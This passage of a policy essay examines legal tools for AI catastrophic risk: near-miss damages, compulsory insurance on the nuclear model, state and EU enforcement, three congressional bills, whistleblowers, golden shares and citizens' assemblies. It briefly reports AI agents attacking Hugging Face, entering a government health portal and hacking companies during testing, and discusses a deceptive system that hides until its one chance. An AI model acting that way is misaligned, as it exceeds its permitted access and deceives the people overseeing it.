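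The calculation fails when the risk is large, because the company can't pay the award. With a 1% chance of the same catastrophe, the award would have to be $10 trillion, but the company in the worked example was worth only $1.5 trillion. Even with a one-in-ten chance that a near miss would bankrupt it, its shareholders would expect to gain about $100 billion from the release, compared with $282 billion without the scheme. The scheme therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not eliminate it.

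Courts would have had many near misses to consider in 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several, including the attack on Hugging Face by roughly 700 OpenAI agents. OpenAI's agents also got into a non-public Australian government health portal, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May. Incidents like these may matter less for their direct losses than for what they suggest about developers' control of their systems.

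A developer that feared such awards might train its models to avoid embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes making the award depend on how closely the risk of the accident is connected to the risk of a catastrophe. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the extra award should be small, because the precaution that would have prevented the error probably does little to prevent a catastrophe. The award should be large if a model escapes from a test, since better containment might have prevented both the escape and a catastrophe.

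Weil also concedes that the scheme would work poorly if a company's leaders expected few warnings before a catastrophe. A deceptive system that waited for its one chance would cause no near misses, so there would be no awards. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil adds that liability deals badly with races between developers, since a court could hardly make one developer pay for harm caused by a rival that had rushed to catch up.

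American law presents other obstacles. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's loss are constitutional, and that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Near-miss damages would charge developers mainly for risks to those people. A penalty set by Congress and collected by the government might face fewer of these limits.

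The scheme could protect the people at risk without any of them having to win a case. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, Hugging Face would have been the one to sue, and fear of its claim would have made developers more careful, to everyone's benefit. But Hugging Face could also have settled quietly or decided not to sue, and the farmer could not have objected.

### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

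Weil's proposal also includes compulsory insurance, and the required amount would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Before releasing a model, a developer would have to show that it could pay. Insurers would have a reason to inspect the developer's safety work, and a developer that no insurer would cover could not release its model.

Nuclear power has worked in a similar way for decades. By the 1950s, American utilities wanted to build reactors, but insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today each nuclear site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident,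 the operator gives up most of the usual legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

Every nuclear operator helps pay for the worst accidents at any plant, so each has a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry founded an institute that inspects all its plants. A shared fund might encourage AI developers to watch each other in the same way, although a handful of companies would have to cover the whole cost.

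In return, the Act limits what the industry owes. If damages exceed the $16 billion, Congress decides whether to pay victims more. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it excuses the industry from paying the full cost of the worst accidents, which it should be most careful to avoid. Japan set no limit, but required insurance of only ¥120 billion for each site. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion. The government had to supply the money and took control of the operator, Tepco.

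Neither country's law helps much with an AI catastrophe that costs trillions. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had less than $1 trillion in combined capital in 2025. Compulsory insurance could still make developers more careful about accidents that cost billions, and many of the same precautions might prevent worse accidents.

Compensation is also harder to get from another country. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated farmland across Europe, but the Soviet Union had not joined any nuclear liability treaty and paid foreign farmers nothing, so several European governments compensated their own. Unless Bangladesh and the United States agreed a similar treaty on AI, the Bangladeshi farmer would probably have to rely on the government of Bangladesh in the same way.

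### Who can enforce the state and European laws

Lawsuits mostly come after an injury, whereas a regulator with the right powers could stop a model's release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this approach partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, after which state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability.

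California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state's emergency office. But only the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81.3 billion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

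The EU's AI Act is stronger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute discussed the Act's gaps with Jahangir, who also questioned whether regulators have enough resources to enforce it.

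Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a national authority, but cannot force it to take action. Under a separate EU law, approved consumer organisations can go further and ask a court to stop a breach that harms or may harm consumers as a group. The words "may harm" could let them go to court before a disaster. However, these organisations act for European consumers, so people elsewhere would benefit only if a court order also protected them.

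The United States has given individuals similar rights in environmental law. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, any person can sue a polluter that breaks certain rules, or sue the federal regulator for failing to do something the Act requires. Congress could include the same rights in an AI law. To have standing under the Constitution, plaintiffs would still have to show an actual or imminent injury of their own.

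A risk of harm is sometimes enough to bring a case. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert had estimated that the rule would give each person about a one-in-200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer, and the group had nearly half a million members. Many estimates of the risk from AI are far higher, but they are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and a court could easily dismiss them as speculation.

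### Three bills in Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table follows that article's comparison and adds details of the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers from *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which describes the July version.

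| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Power to block a model | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary when a catastrophe is imminent | No advanced model could go on release without approval | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
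| Evaluators | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Liability to third parties | Hashim and colleagues mention no new rules | Hashim and colleagues mention no new rules | Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders |

The MONITOR Act has the simplest safeguard for the people at risk, because a developer could not release a model while the government was still deciding. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and would rely on officials to notice the danger in time and act. In the July version, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

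The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which might have caught the danger before OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. It is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues describe as having a liability regime, so it is the most likely to give injured outsiders a new claim of their own. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to stop a model would start almost immediately.

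Each bill would leave stronger state laws in place. In September, a draft by Senate negotiators would instead have overridden them in return for a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills.

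A power to block models is only as effective as the agency that uses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an earlier blueprint for controlling releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. This counts in favour of the SAFE AI Act's approach. Private assessors may also depend on the developers for future work. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently saw this danger, since the July version orders an annual report on assessors' independence from the AI industry.

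Developers are also trying to shape the law. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would let the government block a model only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to do so. A single national authority could act faster and more consistently than 50 states. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. If so, the bill would weaken the public's protection, even though Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider the public.

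### Employees as the public's informants

Regulators and courts can act only on what they know, and a developer's staff often know it first. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. They wrote that without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies accountable. A few weeks earlier, the press had revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

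SB 53 gives some employees part of what the letter asked for. A developer may not punish staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and they can sue if it does. An engineer in another department who happens to discover a problem may get less protection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law does not protect an employee who takes evidence of a catastrophic danger to a newspaper, so the people at risk would learn of the danger only if officials told them.

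No equivalent federal law is in force. A broad draft bill from June 2026 included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, but it might also have overridden the state laws on frontier developers.

Employees can act together too. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a response to their statement. The signatories were using their influence on behalf of people outside their companies. But in November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter that helped defeat directors whose duty was to humanity. Staff are better suited to informing the public than to representing it because they have so much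 of their own money at stake.

Placing evaluators inside the companies would depend less on an employee's courage. The US nuclear regulator has for decades stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, with free access to the site. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) supports independent monitors who would assess risks inside AI companies and report them. Inspectors can grow friendly with the people they inspect, so the nuclear regulator moves them to a different plant after several years.

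### Public directors and golden shares

The people at risk could also have representatives inside a company. Congress tried this in 1962 when it created Comsat, a private company that ran communications satellites. The president appointed three of its 15 directors, and shareholders elected the rest. Like Germany's worker directors, the three could see confidential papers, but the other 12 could always outvote them.

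A public director would also need a clear duty. Directors normally owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders and must keep its secrets. Unless the law changed this, a director appointed for the public might have to keep quiet about evidence that a model was dangerous.

Governments can get a veto without board seats by holding a golden share, a single share with special rights to block certain decisions. Britain kept such shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s, including Rolls-Royce, to prevent foreign takeovers. The US government took one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president block plant closures and the transfer of jobs abroad, among other things. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois but reversed the decision after the administration reportedly threatened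 to use its veto.

A golden share in each frontier developer could work the same way, with a veto over releases instead of plant closures. It would need few new arrangements. Anthropic's trust already exercises its powers through one share with no claim on profits, and a government could ask for a similar share in return for a large contract or access to public land and electricity. The US Steel case suggests that even the threat of a veto can change a company's decision quickly.

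The same case shows the main danger, which is that a government can use this power for purposes other than safety. The administration used it to protect jobs in Illinois. A president with a veto over AI releases could use it to reward political allies or keep a useful model from a rival country. The president would also answer only to American voters. Giving the share to an independent body that could block a release only on safety grounds would reduce the danger of misuse but not remove it.

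### Citizens chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery, usually with quotas so that they resemble the population. They hear from and question experts, then make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters removed the constitutional ban the next year with 66% in favour. Few members began with special knowledge, so the case suggests that ordinary people can handle a difficult moral question if they have time and good information.

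An assembly could represent the whole world. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change had 100 members, chosen by lottery from across the world's population. About two members of a similar assembly would come from Bangladesh. This is the only proposal that gives the farmer even a small chance of taking part directly.

Assemblies take months, and a developer may want to release a model within days, so assemblies could set rules in advance. An assembly might decide, for example, that no release should carry more than a one-in-a-million chance of mass death, and leave a regulator to apply the limit. The public would then have decided how much risk is acceptable, though the regulator would still have to estimate the risk of each release.

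Governments can also ignore an assembly. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly would give the people at risk an enforceable right only if a law required the company or regulator to follow the assembly's decision.

### What companies did with public advice

AI developers have asked the public for advice. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how its models should behave. One team used online discussions, summarised by AI, to write rules on subjects such as medical advice. It found that a process with more than 1,500 participants could take two weeks and cost about $10,000. Between 75% and 81% of people supported the resulting rules, and support was at least 70% across age, racial, religious and party groups. OpenAI said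 from the start that the experiments would not bind it.

The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting list matched the principles Anthropic had written, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The two models were about equally capable and helpful, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test of stereotypes.

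Anthropic and OpenAI have both consulted the public on how their models should behave, but each company decided which advice to take. Anthropic kept its own principles and added one of the public's, on respect for people with disabilities, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers, and it changed some of its rules where people disagreed with them.

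Participants in these exercises also gave their views on how a chatbot should talk, not on whether a company should release it. Their preference for an objective chatbot doesn't show what chance of catastrophe they would accept.

Facebook, now Meta, once went further. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to its rules, and promised to obey the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted on a proposal that included abolishing the votes, and 88% opposed it. Around 300 million people would have had to vote for the result to be binding, but fewer than 0.1% of users did, and the company abolished the votes. A right that needs hundreds of millions of people to act at once is of little practical use, and a company can usually take back a right it granted voluntarily.

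### Voters who want different things

Henry Hansmann argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that shared control works best among people who want the same thing. Farmers' cooperatives, for example, often handle a single crop, so their members benefit from the same decisions. Shareholders mostly want higher profits. The people at risk have more varied interests, since they include patients waiting for new drugs, workers who fear for their jobs and parents who fear for their children's lives.

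Majority voting can fail to produce a clear winner in such a group. Suppose a third of voters ranks releasing a model first, testing it further second and cancelling it third. Another third ranks testing first, cancelling second and release third. The last third most wants to cancel the model but would rather release it than go on testing, because they fear it will escape from the laboratory. Two-thirds then prefer release to testing, two-thirds prefer testing to cancelling, and two-thirds prefer cancelling to release, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result.

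This is a good reason not to let eight billion people run a company. It is a weaker reason to deny them a veto, because a vote on whether a release is safe enough has only two possible answers. Nearly all of them also want to stay alive, and that shared interest is stronger than most shareholders' interest in profit. Hansmann's argument therefore supports giving them a narrow power to stop dangerous releases and leaving the rest of the business to directors.

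### Governments with their own interests

Most of these proposals rely on a government to act for the public, and a 2026 dispute showed how a government's own interests can interfere with that. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. After talks failed in February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, The Hill reported. The department also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that could help a foreign enemy.

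Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which would violate the right to free speech. In a separate case the following month, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

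The government had a serious argument, since elected officials have a better claim than a company's executives to decide how a country defends itself, and the department said it would obey the law. The dispute was also about how the military could use a model, not whether a model was safe to release. But the government wanted to remove a safeguard that the developer wanted to keep. If the government could also have refused to license the developer's next model, it would have had much more power to make the developer give in.

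But without government action, the decision stays with the developers, whose interests conflict with the public's more directly than the government's do. Congress could reduce the danger by giving the power to block models to officials who do not buy them for the military, and by requiring those officials to publish reasons that a court can review. Letting officials stop a release but not demand changes to a model would also be safer.

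Judicial review protected Anthropic because it had lost business and so had standing to sue. The people at risk would instead need protection from a government that approved a reckless release because it wanted the model for itself. If only the developer can challenge the regulator's decisions, courts will never hear complaints that the regulator was too lenient.
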